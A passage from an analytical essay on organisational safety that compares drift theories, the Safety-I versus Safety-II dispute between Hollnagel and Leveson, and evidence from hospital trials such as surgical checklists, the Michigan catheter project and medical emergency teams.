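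Snook calls the gradual separation of a group's local practice from written procedure *practical drift*. It may do no harm while groups rarely depend on each other. When they suddenly do, each assumes that the others still follow the written procedure. The fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone, so they had little reason to expect friendly helicopters there. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* analyses the same accident as a failure to control how the groups worked together.

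Dekker's *drift into failure*, described in his 2011 book of that name, is a broader idea. Whole organisations and their regulators move towards danger in small steps, often without breaking any rule. He uses the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000, killing 88 people, after a screw mechanism that moved part of its tail wore out. When the original version of the aircraft was new, the recommended interval for greasing the mechanism was about 300 flight hours. By the time of the crash, it was about 2,550 hours, more than eight times as long. The regulator had approved the airline's extension, and each step seemed reasonable compared with the last.

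These ideas suggest different checks. People outside a project might catch the normalisation of deviance by reviewing the anomalies that its engineers have accepted. To find practical drift, groups need to compare what each does with what the others assume it does. Dekker's slow drift is visible only to someone who compares current practice with the original design, not just with last year's practice.

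### Workarounds that hide faults

Adaptation can also hide the faults that made it necessary. Jabin (2026), in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, argues that when clinicians make up for a badly designed computer system, the system appears to work, so managers see no reason to fix it. The nurses who stamped "STOP" on a paper chart because their software made two kinds of order look alike may have protected their patients, but they also made the software's fault harder to notice. A temporary nurse who didn't know about the stamp could still misread an order.

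Incident reports often miss problems like this. People report events, such as a patient getting the wrong drug, more readily than a confusing screen that annoys everyone every day. Managers may also judge a computer system by how rarely it goes down. In Jabin's example, a laboratory result reaches the doctor late because one system is slow to update another. The screen shows older data, care continues, and nobody notices the delay until the patient gets worse.

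Hidden adaptation also makes spare capacity look like waste. Woods warns that people under pressure to produce more can unintentionally cut the resources that staff use to cope with surprises. If two nurses always do the work of three, a manager may conclude that the ward needs only two.

Jabin's explanation is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and the argument is hard to disprove if an absence of incidents can also indicate hidden danger. Hospitals could test it by having observers count workarounds on each ward before a software update. If workarounds hide serious faults, wards with more workarounds should have more trouble after the update, even if they had reported no more incidents than other wards beforehand.

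### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Explanations based on drift are especially prone to hindsight bias, because anyone who writes the history of an accident can pick out the steps that led to it. Work also improves through small departures from established practice. Doctors used to keep people in bed for weeks after a heart attack, and gradually shortened this to days. If many patients had died after the shorter stays, the same changes would look like drift.

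Perrow's complaint about missing comparisons also applies to Vaughan, Snook and Dekker. They all start from disasters, so they can explain how drift happens but not how often it leads to harm.

Sometimes, though, the evidence existed beforehand. The presidential commission that investigated *Challenger* found damage or gas leaks on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F, but on only three of 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven affected flights included all four of the coldest. Thiokol's engineers had suspected cold weather before the accident, so temperature wasn't picked out in hindsight. The people arguing the night before the launch didn't see the pattern because they compared only the flights with damage.

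The danger to the Black Hawks was also partly visible. Anyone who compared the helicopters' identification codes with those the fighters checked for could have found the mismatch and seen that a defence wasn't working, even though they couldn't have known that 26 people would die.

People may be able to detect drift before an accident if they decide what safety margin they want to keep and then measure it. Suppose a busy ward wants one nurse to check each drug instead of two. The ward can find out how many errors the second nurse catches now, and whether the pharmacy relies on that second check. It can also make sure it can restore the second check, which will be hard if managers use the change to cut the roster. Before starting, the staff should write down what would make them stop, such as more than 2 uncaught errors in 1,000 doses. If they reach 3 and raise the limit to 4 without new evidence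 that this is safe, they can tell that they are normalising deviance.

A ward that passes all these tests could still misjudge its safety, because it might be measuring the wrong margin. *Challenger*'s engineers measured O-ring erosion and compared it with a limit. But that limit was for how much damage a ring could survive, so it was of little use in predicting whether a cold ring would seal at all.

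Such indicators may not predict accidents, but there is some direct evidence for saturation. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2015) studied 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals and estimated that deaths increased once occupancy passed about 92.5%. Occupancy is therefore a promising warning sign, but the study estimated the threshold from the same records that showed the increase, and another hospital's threshold may be different.

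The evidence on drift is less direct. In audits, airline crews who deliberately broke procedures also made more unintentional errors. The rate of deliberate breaches might therefore be a useful indicator, but the audits didn't test whether it predicted accidents. Cook and Rasmussen wrote in 2005 that little or no work was being done to track how close a healthcare system was to its limits. Woods proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, but he supports this mainly with case studies.

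To validate an indicator of drift, researchers would have to choose it in advance, record it at many sites, and see whether the worst-scoring sites later had more accidents. If each site averages one serious accident a century, 50 sites would have only about five in ten years, too few to distinguish a good indicator from a bad one. Hospitals may be the best place to try, because patients suffer harm often enough for researchers to count it.

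## Do success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments?

Erik Hollnagel says that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. The nurse in charge of the short-staffed ward let the paperwork wait while she watched her two sickest patients, and in the morning everyone was fine. On another night, the same choice could leave a dose unrecorded, and a nurse on the next shift might give it again. If many accidents are like this, people who study only accidents will keep finding fault with ordinary work without learning how it usually succeeds.

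### Hollnagel's case for Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, argues that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. It starts from the claim that nobody can fully describe a modern air traffic system, because it changes before anyone can finish the description. Instructions therefore have gaps, which staff fill by adjusting their work to the time, equipment and information they have. Because these are limited, the adjustments are approximate. They are nearly always good enough, but occasionally several combine badly and cause an accident, even though everyone did roughly what they do every day.

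If this is right, managers can't prevent the failures by removing the adjustments, because the successes depend on them too. Rasmussen's civil servants, who could strike by following the rules exactly, are an extreme example. Hollnagel therefore wants to redefine safety, from having as few things as possible go wrong (Safety-I) to having as many things as possible go right under conditions that keep changing (Safety-II).

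He also has a practical argument that depends little on the theory. If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, safety departments spend most of their effort on the one failure and hardly look at the other 9,999 cases. In 2012, airlines had 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, or one in 500,000. Events that rare are hard to learn from, while ordinary work happens every day, in small steps that people can watch and change. Accident counts also become less useful as safety improves. European planners wanted to make air traffic ten times safer, and EUROCONTROL asks how anyone could measure that by counting the drop in things that go wrong.

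The white paper calls the two approaches complementary and doesn't propose ending accident investigations. It accepts that familiar methods can deal with most adverse events, and it warns that many accidents come from shortcuts that accumulate where supervision is poor.

### Leveson's reply

In 2020, Leveson called Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources from methods that work better. She complained that Hollnagel spends 200 pages of his 2014 book attacking successful practices and then recommends keeping them. In a later paper, she restated the critique for hospitals, disputing Hollnagel's description of Safety-I as reactive. Hospitals sterilise their instruments before anyone catches an infection, and engineers look for hazards before they build anything.

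She is right that "reactive" is a poor description of safety engineering. The white paper itself quotes a definition of safety from the United Nations' aviation agency that includes "a continuing process of hazard identification". But some of what Hollnagel criticises is real. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 5,495 safety staff in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60% of them checked whether people complied with policies and procedures, though they also assessed risks in advance, so their work wasn't purely reactive.

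Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), who also criticize Safety-II, support Hollnagel on this point in *Variability*. They write as engineers who worry about relying on human ingenuity, yet they say that some operating procedures read like a computer program. They also say that many industries employ people because no machine can do the job yet, but expect them to behave like robots.

This may be partly because Hollnagel and Leveson have different industries in mind. Leveson accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety, which protects employees from injury, with the safety of engineered systems such as aircraft. The safety staff in the survey presumably worked mostly on workplace safety. Safety-I is a caricature of how engineers design aircraft, but it seems a fair description of some companies' safety departments.

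Leveson's objection to the phrase "goes right" is stronger. Leveson points out that something goes right when patients enjoy their hospital meals, or when a chemical plant meets its daily quota. The plant can meet its quota while polluting the area around it, so more success doesn't have to mean fewer accidents. If Hollnagel defined "going right" as nobody being harmed, making as many things as possible go right would be the same as making as few as possible go wrong, and Safety-II would no longer be a new definition of safety. His supporters would do better to present it as advice about which events to study.

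Leveson is also puzzled by Hollnagel's claim that "things basically happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome". A driver who brakes in time avoids a collision, and one who brakes too late doesn't, so different things happened. The braking was different, but the driving that led up to it may have been the same. Suppose a driver glances at her mirror hundreds of times a week, and one day the car in front stops during a glance. An investigator who asks only why she braked late will find the glance, but needs to know about normal driving to see that it wasn't unusual.

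Leveson worries mainly that studying success makes people overconfident. Clinics used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The machine had a design flaw that caused harm only after operators changed how they worked. Even without such a change, a few hundred successes are weak evidence of safety. If a machine seriously harms 1 patient in 100, the chance of 300 treatments without harm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clinic with a perfect record over 300 treatments therefore can't be confident that the risk is much below 1%.

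But Leveson goes too far when she says that people learn only, or at least mostly, from failure. Tens of millions of uneventful flights are good evidence that flying is safe under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence about a new aircraft or a new way of using an old one.

### Safety as control

Leveson's alternative is her accident model, STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat is a simple controller that turns the heating on or off according to a temperature reading, which is its *feedback*. If somebody puts the sensor next to a radiator, the thermostat will turn off the heating in a cold room, even though no part of it is broken.

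In STAMP, a controller can be a person, a computer program, a company or a regulator. Its job is to keep something within safe limits, which Leveson calls *safety constraints*. For example, a hospital has to make sure no patient gets a drug meant for someone else. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls, and relies on feedback to keep that picture accurate. Controllers also control other controllers. A regulator sets rules for hospitals, managers direct wards, and nurses operate pumps, while reports and readings go back up to the level above.

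An accident happens when these controls fail to enforce a safety constraint. This can happen because nobody set the constraint, an instruction never arrived, or two people each expected the other to act. Often a controller's process model is wrong because feedback was missing, late or misleading, as with the indicator light at Three Mile Island.

Leveson describes a real hospital case to illustrate this kind of analysis. A patient was harmed because nobody gave a drug that was needed before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had caused no trouble. But this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, and nobody had told her. The doctor and nurse didn't discuss the drug at handover because they had never needed to. The electronic record didn't show who was responsible for giving it, and everyone thought somebody else was. This happened three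 times before investigators used Leveson's methods to find out why.

Retraining the nurse would have left most of these problems in place. The analysis instead suggests changing the handover, the electronic record and the way the hospital introduces new operations.

Yet the case also fits Hollnagel's theory well. The nurse did what she had always done, and it went wrong because the conditions had changed. Investigators could explain her action only by finding out how the work had normally gone right. Leveson's own example is therefore a good reason to study normal work, though she writes that she cannot imagine why investigators would spend time on it.

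Investigators can find inadequate control after any accident, so finding it doesn't confirm STAMP. Reason's latent conditions have the same weakness. A better test is whether STAMP helps engineers find, before accidents happen, hazards that other methods miss. That is the purpose of STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis.

Leveson emphasises control, but she doesn't want operators to behave like machines. She says that engineers keep people in systems because people can deal with events nobody foresaw. Drawing on Rasmussen, she adds that they can do this only if the design lets them notice that something is wrong, get accurate information about the system in time, and intervene. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were highly trained, but without power they lost their instruments and much of their ability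 to act.

These conditions matter even for small adaptations. The nurse could correct the infusion pump because its display showed the old rate and its controls let her change it. If the display had not shown the rate, she might not have prevented the overdose, even with the same skill and attention.

### One shortcut in 10,000 shifts

Counting can sometimes show whether an adjustment leads to harm. Suppose nurses on several wards save time by giving a drug without scanning the patient's wristband. Over 10,000 shifts, they use this shortcut on 9,000, and 10 shifts end with a patient being harmed.

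| | Shifts without harm | Shifts with harm | All shifts | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 8,991 | 9 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| Without the shortcut | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The risk of harm is the same with or without the shortcut, which appears in 9 of the 10 reports of harm and 8,991 of the 9,990 successful shifts, or 90% of each. But an investigator who reads only the reports of harm will probably blame the shortcut, while a researcher who studies only the successful shifts may decide that it helps the wards succeed.

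Neither of them can work out the risk from what they have. The ten reports of harm would look the same whether nurses had used the shortcut on only 5,000 of the 10,000 shifts or on 9,900. With 5,000, the risk would be 9 in 5,000 with the shortcut and 1 in 5,000 without it, so the shortcut would be nine times as dangerous. With 9,900, the risk would be 9 in 9,900 with the shortcut and 1 in 100 without it, so the shifts without it would be 11 times as dangerous.

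The successful shifts aren't enough either. If none of the ten harmful shifts had involved the shortcut, the researcher would still have seen the same 9,990 successes, but the risk would have been about 1% without the shortcut and zero with it.

Perrow made the same point about investigators who never visit the plants that didn't explode. Ale and colleagues call it the denominator problem and compare it to a car defect that investigators discover after a crash. The maker often has to recall tens of thousands of cars that have the same defect but never crashed.

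Counting also makes Hollnagel's claim testable. If success and failure come from the same adjustments, each adjustment should be about as common when things go badly as when they go well. The wristband shortcut passes this test, but some real departures from procedure don't seem to. Airline crews who deliberately broke procedures also made more unintentional errors, and nurses who skipped identity checks made more errors with intravenous drugs. Hollnagel could reply that accidents come from combinations of common adjustments. That may be true, but researchers would then have to count the combinations, which takes much more data.

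Even the full table doesn't prove that the shortcut is harmless. With only ten harmful shifts, chance could hide a large difference in risk. A standard 95% confidence interval for the risk with the shortcut runs from about one-seventh to 44 times the risk without it. Nurses may also choose when to use the shortcut. If they skip the scan mostly when their patients are less ill, those shifts should have been safer to begin with, so an equal risk would suggest that the shortcut does harm.

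Finally, counting can reveal only dangers that people have already encountered. If the wards have never had two patients with the same name, 10,000 shifts are a poor guide to what will happen when they do. Someone has to think of that possibility in advance, as Leveson recommends.

### Is there evidence for Safety-II?

Cooper (2020) says more bluntly in *The Emperor has no clothes* that the main claims of Safety-II and related movements, including Dekker's "Safety Differently", are untested. No peer-reviewed study had shown that these approaches reduced injuries, although companies and some regulators had already adopted them. These companies also kept using ordinary safety methods, so it would be hard to know which had caused any improvement. Cooper asks for field experiments to test whether systems with more adaptive capacity are safer.

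That is a reasonable request, but some of Cooper's other arguments against Safety-II are weaker. One is that if 99.9% of landings at Chicago's O'Hare airport were safe, there would still be two unsafe landings a day. This shows that 99.9% isn't good enough, which Hollnagel doesn't deny. He wants to study the successful landings, and that doesn't require airports to accept the unsafe ones.

Cooper's more interesting evidence comes from deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide for themselves when to stop and keep fishing in increasingly dangerous conditions. The rate of fatal accidents is about half as high where the industry has formal safety structures. Cooper treats this as a direct comparison between the two philosophies. But a skipper who is under pressure to bring home a catch and has nobody to call a halt lacks most of what resilience engineers recommend. The comparison is better evidence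 against leaving safety entirely to the people on the spot, which Dekker came close to proposing when he called for "safety anarchists" who trust people more than process.

Australian construction firms provide a closer test of measuring what goes right. Since 1994, some have used "positive performance indicators" to record what they do to manage safety. Cooper reports that researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes. But the indicators mostly measure management activities, so we can't learn much from them about how workers adjust to problems.

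Ale and colleagues worry more about how Safety-II might affect engineers. If designers expect people to cope with whatever happens, they have less reason to analyse what could go wrong or to pay for protection against it. A society that can rebuild a collapsed bridge is in one sense resilient to bridge collapses, but a bridge that is likely to collapse is still not safe enough.

Ale and colleagues illustrate coping gone wrong with the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Airlines regularly diverted aircraft to small airfields, paired pilots with very different experience, dealt with controllers who spoke limited English, and took off in poor visibility. These practices helped keep flights moving, but that day they combined to cause the collision. Hollnagel could use the same example to show that success and failure have the same sources. He disagrees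 with Ale and colleagues mainly about how to respond, because they are much more willing to restrict what people do.

A company could also check their prediction about engineers by comparing how much hazard analysis it did before and after adopting Safety-II, and how often it acted on the results. If both fell, trust in human coping might be weakening prevention, though the company would have to rule out other causes, such as budget cuts.

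### Guided adaptability

Provan and colleagues, who include Woods and Dekker, propose a middle position called *guided adaptability*. It keeps planning, hazard analysis and rules, but assumes that every plan is incomplete. They contrast it with "centralised control", in which experts decide what is safe and everyone else follows the plan, and describe the change as a move from "plan and conform" to "plan and revise".

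To do this, an organisation has to anticipate trouble, keep people and equipment in reserve, share information between departments, and learn from ordinary work before anything goes wrong. Safety staff therefore spend much of their time where the work happens. They find out how people are adapting and why they need to, then decide which adaptations to support and which to stop. They also help managers accept the costs of caution, for example by celebrating a contract the company lost because its price included the cost of safety.

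A hospital safety officer might find that nurses skip the wristband scan because the scanner doesn't reach some beds. The hospital could buy a longer cable. Until it arrives, the officer might let nurses type in the patient's number for most drugs but require a second nurse to check the dangerous ones. Ale and colleagues would probably approve, since they say that when people have to break rules to keep a system working, somebody should change the design, change the rules or enforce them.

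The difficult part, as Provan and colleagues admit, is deciding which adaptations to support, because safety staff have to act on less definite information than they would have after an accident. An observer can easily see that a shortcut saves two minutes, but not that it doubles a risk of 1 in 1,000. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 shifts with the shortcut and as many without it. One ward with three shifts a day would take more than 40 years to provide them.

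The hospital could get an answer sooner by combining data from many wards, or by counting events more common than harm, such as a nurse nearly giving a drug to the wrong patient. It could also analyse what the scan protects against and whether any other defence does the same. Provan and colleagues list STAMP among the methods that safety staff might use, so their proposal can draw on Leveson's work as well as Hollnagel's.

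### Which disagreements are real?

Some of the dispute is about words. Hollnagel and Leveson both think systems need flexible people, and neither wants to study only successes or only failures. Both accept that performance varies and that somebody has to keep it within acceptable limits.

EUROCONTROL and Leveson also use "emergence" differently. Leveson calls properties such as safety "emergent" because they depend on how parts interact, and thinks designers can control them. EUROCONTROL contrasts emergence with causality, and groups STAMP with Safety-I because STAMP works back from consequences to causes. It says that some accidents come from brief combinations of conditions that investigators can only reconstruct. But such a combination is still a cause, even if it leaves no trace. As Ale and colleagues point out, an event isn't unforeseeable just because nobody foresaw it.

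Safety experts disagree about where to put effort. EUROCONTROL recommends choosing events to study by how often they happen, not by how severe they are. This makes sense for a hospital, where small problems are common and can add up to a lot of harm, but it is poor advice for a nuclear plant, where the worst accident may never have happened before. Leveson would rather remove a hazard than help people cope with it. For example, a hospital can buy tubes for drugs, oxygen and nutrition with incompatible connectors, so that nobody can join the wrong ones. These cost more than tubes with universal connectors, but staff no longer have to catch that mistake. A hospital that can afford either the tubes or a study of how nurses work, but not both, has to choose between them, even if the two approaches are complementary.

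Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about how far to rely on human adjustment. Hollnagel thinks designers will always leave gaps for people to fill. Leveson accepts that designers can't foresee everything, but expects better analysis to leave fewer gaps. In a passage Leveson quotes, Hollnagel objects that constraining what people do also affects the results they want. She replies that a constraint can still be worth having, citing locked cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Leveson still supports the locks because she thinks attempts to break into a cockpit are a much more likely danger. Arguments about any adjustment or constraint should likewise weigh how often each outcome happens and how bad it is.

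The hardest disagreement is over what counts as evidence. Both sides claim aviation as a success. EUROCONTROL credits its safety record to pilots, controllers and engineers who adjust their work, while Leveson credits the design of the whole system. Airlines have both, so we can't tell from their record how much each contributes. Cooper would judge a safety programme by whether it reduces incidents and injuries, but Hollnagel would also count improvements in everyday work. A fair trial could measure both outcomes by assigning some hospitals to redesign their main hazards, others to study and support everyday adjustments, and others to carry on as before. Everyone would agree on the measures of harm before the trial began.

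## Does managing for adaptation reduce harm?

Hospitals have tried many practices based on Safety-II, but very few have checked whether the practices protect patients. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, searched eight databases for such practices, excluding FRAM because others had already reviewed it. They found 22 articles describing 16 tools. Five only proposed or discussed a tool. The other 17 had data, but mostly about whether the tool was practical, whether it revealed how people really worked, and whether staff liked it.

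Only one of the 22 seems to have measured whether harm to patients fell. In that one, an acute medical unit in the United Kingdom chose a "save of the month", worked out why that patient's care had gone well, and tried to make that happen more reliably. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half, but the exact fall is unclear because the review gives the rates before and after in different units of measurement. The medical unit also tested safety measures at its daily briefings, and those measures might have worked just as well if staff had got the ideas from studying failures.

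A children's intensive care unit used praise in a similar way, sending positive feedback to staff who prescribed antibiotics well. Antibiotic use fell by 6.5%. That is probably good, but it doesn't show whether the children did better.

### Praise, huddles and debriefs

The review found more research on *Learning from Excellence*, in which staff report good work by colleagues, than on any other tool. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Norwegian unit for patients recovering from anaesthesia used it. A nurse scanned a code on a poster and wrote who had done something excellent, what it was, and how to make it happen more often. The manager then sent the text to the colleague. Every other week a small team picked two reports, and a nurse spent about five minutes asking the people involved what had made the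 work go well.

The researchers compared the unit's staff surveys with those of an intensive care unit in the same hospital, for two years before the programme and two years during it. None of the four measures changed significantly. Relative to the other unit, the odds of a positive answer rose by about 34% for teamwork and fell by about 14% for safety climate.

This is weak evidence that the programme does nothing. The teamwork result is compatible with anything from a 14% fall in the odds to a doubling. The published standard errors also suggest that the analysis treated each nurse's answers to several questions as coming from different people, which would make the true uncertainty larger than reported. The comparison unit grew from 121 staff to 141 during the study, which could have hidden a benefit. The study did not measure harm to patients.

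The programme could also make nurses who never received a report feel unappreciated or left out. This was one reason the unit stopped reading a successful event aloud before every shift.

*Safety huddles* are short meetings about the day's work. Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (*Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, 2022) studied a Swedish neonatal unit that developed its own huddles with Hollnagel's help. For five to ten minutes in the afternoon, staff answered questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" Someone took notes, and the group colour-coded each meeting by whether they had learned from ordinary work, learned from a bad event, only reported a bad event, or not reflected at all. The unit planned to meet daily but later settled for twice a week.

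Four rounds of surveys produced 151 responses and showed almost no change in safety culture. In one of the few changes, staff became less likely to say they pointed out when something was about to go wrong. A change of managers and the pandemic might explain that, but one person commented that nobody dared to say anything negative.

Staff found it hard to learn from things that had gone well. One nurse recalled the group congratulating themselves on covering each other's coffee breaks. They had a more useful discussion about a mistake with a drug that came in two dilutions. Later, a nurse caught nearly the same mistake before giving the drug. If the discussion helped her, it is a good argument for huddles, but not for learning from what goes well, because the group had discussed an error.

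*Debriefs* take place after a particular piece of work. In one British version, a team chooses what to discuss, asks what helped or hindered, draws a lesson and decides who will act on it. A Dutch surgical team changed its regular meeting to spend 20 minutes on all current inpatients and 10 on severe adverse events. About 61% of those surveyed agreed that the new format made them reflect on their own decisions.

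Hollnagel's *Resilience Analysis Grid* is a way to assess four abilities of a whole organisation: responding to events, monitoring what is happening, learning from experience and anticipating what may come. The organisation writes questions about each ability, such as whether it has a list of events it is ready for and when anyone last revised it. Staff rate the answers, plot them on a chart with four axes, and repeat the exercise later to see what has changed.

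The grid can reveal gaps. When Wahl and colleagues sorted staff comments about the huddles under the four abilities, they found many examples of learning and responding but only one of monitoring, which was about watching individual patients. But the grid records what people think of their organisation, so staff at an overconfident hospital may rate it highly.

### Controlled trials

*Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention, improve patient safety in hospitals?* (Van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) sets out a Dutch team's plan for a much better test. In this *stepped-wedge* trial, every ward would eventually get the programme, but each would start at a randomly assigned time, so researchers could compare wards that had started with wards still waiting. The trial was to cover screening frail older patients, using high-risk drugs, and checking patients' medicines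 before they go home.

In *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) interviewed 63 staff, mapped how nine wards checked discharge medicines, and showed each ward where practice differed from protocol. Eight wards proposed improvements, but only three had put one into effect. The pandemic made it impossible to randomise the wards, so they could not estimate the effect on safety.

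Many of these improvements were rules or reminders. One hospital adopted a single procedure for weekend discharges, and one ward decided to remind doctors to start the paperwork at least four hours before a patient left. So studying how people adapt can lead to more standardisation, which Leveson would presumably welcome.

Outside healthcare, Griffith University (2017) and the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths tested what happens when a company removes safety rules. They began with a pilot in seven Queensland stores, followed by a controlled trial in 30 supermarkets under three conditions. A trial of this size could show whether a store's safety paperwork prevents common injuries such as cuts and strained backs, but it would provide little evidence about fires, and less about chemical plants. Three years later, Cooper still knew of no peer-reviewed study in which such an approach had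 reduced injuries. RMIT University's *Safeguard conference* page describes a current trial of a tool for removing needless safety rules from construction projects.

The most informative trial is the MERIT study (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), which is older than the term Safety-II. It tested medical emergency teams, specialists whom any nurse can call to a patient who is getting worse. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) counts these teams as a way to build a hospital's capacity to respond. Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or carry on as before. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions together came to 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.9 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

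Staff in the hospitals with emergency teams often didn't call them, even for patients who met the criteria. The software company that Cook and Long studied had the same problem until it automated the call for help. So although the trial shows that a hospital can add spare capacity without clearly reducing harm, it doesn't show that emergency teams are useless.

### Why Safety-II is hard to put into practice

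Verhagen and colleagues sympathise with Safety-II, which makes their list of its difficulties more convincing. The first is that its supporters haven't explained how it fits with the methods hospitals already use. Verhagen and colleagues suggest standardising repetitive, predictable work and leaving more room for judgement where patients have several illnesses or many teams are involved. This is sensible, but most hospital work mixes the two kinds. Even when treating a patient with five illnesses, a nurse has routine tasks to get right, such as connecting the correct tube.

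It is also difficult to move from describing work to improving it. FRAM can show that doctors order tests at varying times, but it gives little guidance on what to do about it. In his book on the method, Hollnagel suggests "dampening" variation that is getting out of control, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that the established ways of doing this constrain people, just as Safety-I does. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* adds that few healthcare studies using the method have tested the improvements they suggested.

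Another problem is that hospitals have far more ordinary work to study than adverse events. They already struggle to learn from adverse events, which regulators expect them to investigate first. Studying normal work properly is also slow. For one of the tools in the 2025 review, researchers spent between 60 and 104 hours on observation alone. Staff have little time for new systems either. Those who helped design a learning tool in *Learning does not just happen* (Haraldseid-Driftland, Lyng and colleagues, 2023) said they didn't want another login.

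Verhagen and colleagues propose using incidents to choose which ordinary work to study, which would make the task much smaller. A hospital that keeps having trouble with drugs before surgery, for example, can find out how staff usually manage them. Accident investigators can also ask what was ordinary about the case.

The last difficulty is how to measure success. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by adverse events, because these are Safety-I measures. They suggest borrowing methods from education, such as portfolios in which an organisation documents and reflects on its abilities. Such methods could help a hospital improve, but they can't replace counting harm, because a hospital could produce an excellent portfolio while injuring as many patients as before.

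### Checklists and catheters

Larger studies have tested rules, with mixed results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in stages before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 operations before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

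Ontario then introduced checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the halving in the earlier study.

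The difference has several possible explanations. Ontario's patients were less likely to die in the first place. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so some of its improvement may have had other causes. Ontario hospitals, which had to publish how often they used the checklist, reported using it nearly all the time, but a team can tick every box while nobody is listening. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can probably help, but ordering hospitals to use it may not be enough.

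The Michigan Keystone project tried to prevent infections from catheters that run into large veins near the heart. It asked doctors to do five things, including washing their hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart, and nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported that the average rate in 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months.

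Many people credited the checklist. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011) argued that the project had also persuaded staff that infections were a problem they could solve, created a network of units that didn't want to fall behind each other, and given those units regular figures on their own infections. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the success, and Pronovost was one of its authors.

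England later ran a similar programme, Matching Michigan. Infections fell by more than half, but they were also falling in units that hadn't joined yet, so the programme may have contributed little to the drop. The original Michigan study had no comparison group, and a similar trend might have contributed to its results.

Verhagen and colleagues reinterpret the surgical checklist and the Michigan project in terms of Safety-II. On their view, a checklist can be a briefing in which the team considers what might go wrong and what resources it has. In Michigan, staff had to redesign their daily work or change the checklist to fit their own unit. If these changes produced the improvement, the results favour rules that staff adapt over rules that managers merely impose.

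That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. None of these studies randomly assigned some hospitals to adapt a checklist and others to use it unchanged. It is also too easy to explain any result this way, by crediting adaptation when a checklist works and blaming mere compliance when it doesn't. To test the idea, researchers would have to record each hospital's changes to its checklist before they knew how many patients had died.

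People can also adapt by making rules. Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced secretary who made her own checklist for patients who had to stop taking blood thinners before surgery. It wasn't officially her job, but when a plan looked unusual, she phoned the doctor to ask whether it was deliberate. A hospital that noticed could give the checklist to every secretary, but it would also have to make sure they felt free to phone.

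### Measuring harm when accidents are rare

If an accident is rare enough, no practical trial can show that a programme prevents it. In 2012, airlines had one accident per 500,000 flights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in that rate, researchers would need about 176 million flights with the programme and another 176 million without it. Together, that is more than nine years of all the world's flights at the 2012 level.

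Researchers therefore measure something more common, usually staff survey scores, and hope that it predicts harm. Birkeli and colleagues cite research linking high scores with safer care, but good staffing may both make nurses happier and keep patients safer. If so, raising the scores with praise would not protect anyone. Scores can also start too high to show much improvement. On the Swedish neonatal unit, the typical answer to nearly every question was already 4 or 5 out of 5 before the huddles began.

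Compliance with a procedure can also be a poor measure, as it was in Ontario. Incident reports are ambiguous because they can rise when more harm occurs or when people report more honestly, as they should under a good safety programme.

One better measure of adaptation would be the share of patients who die after a major complication, because it depends on how well people cope with trouble. It also measures harm directly, and it varied widely between American hospitals in the surgical study by Ghaferi and colleagues. But it can mislead, because a hospital that starts recording mild complications will seem to have become better at saving patients.

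To find out whether a survey or Hollnagel's grid predicts harm, researchers have to run a trial that changes hospitals' scores and check whether harm changes too. Showing that good hospitals score well isn't enough. If the scores predict harm, the hospitals whose scores improve most should also have the largest falls in harm, and researchers should state in advance how strong that link must be.

### A trial that could settle the question

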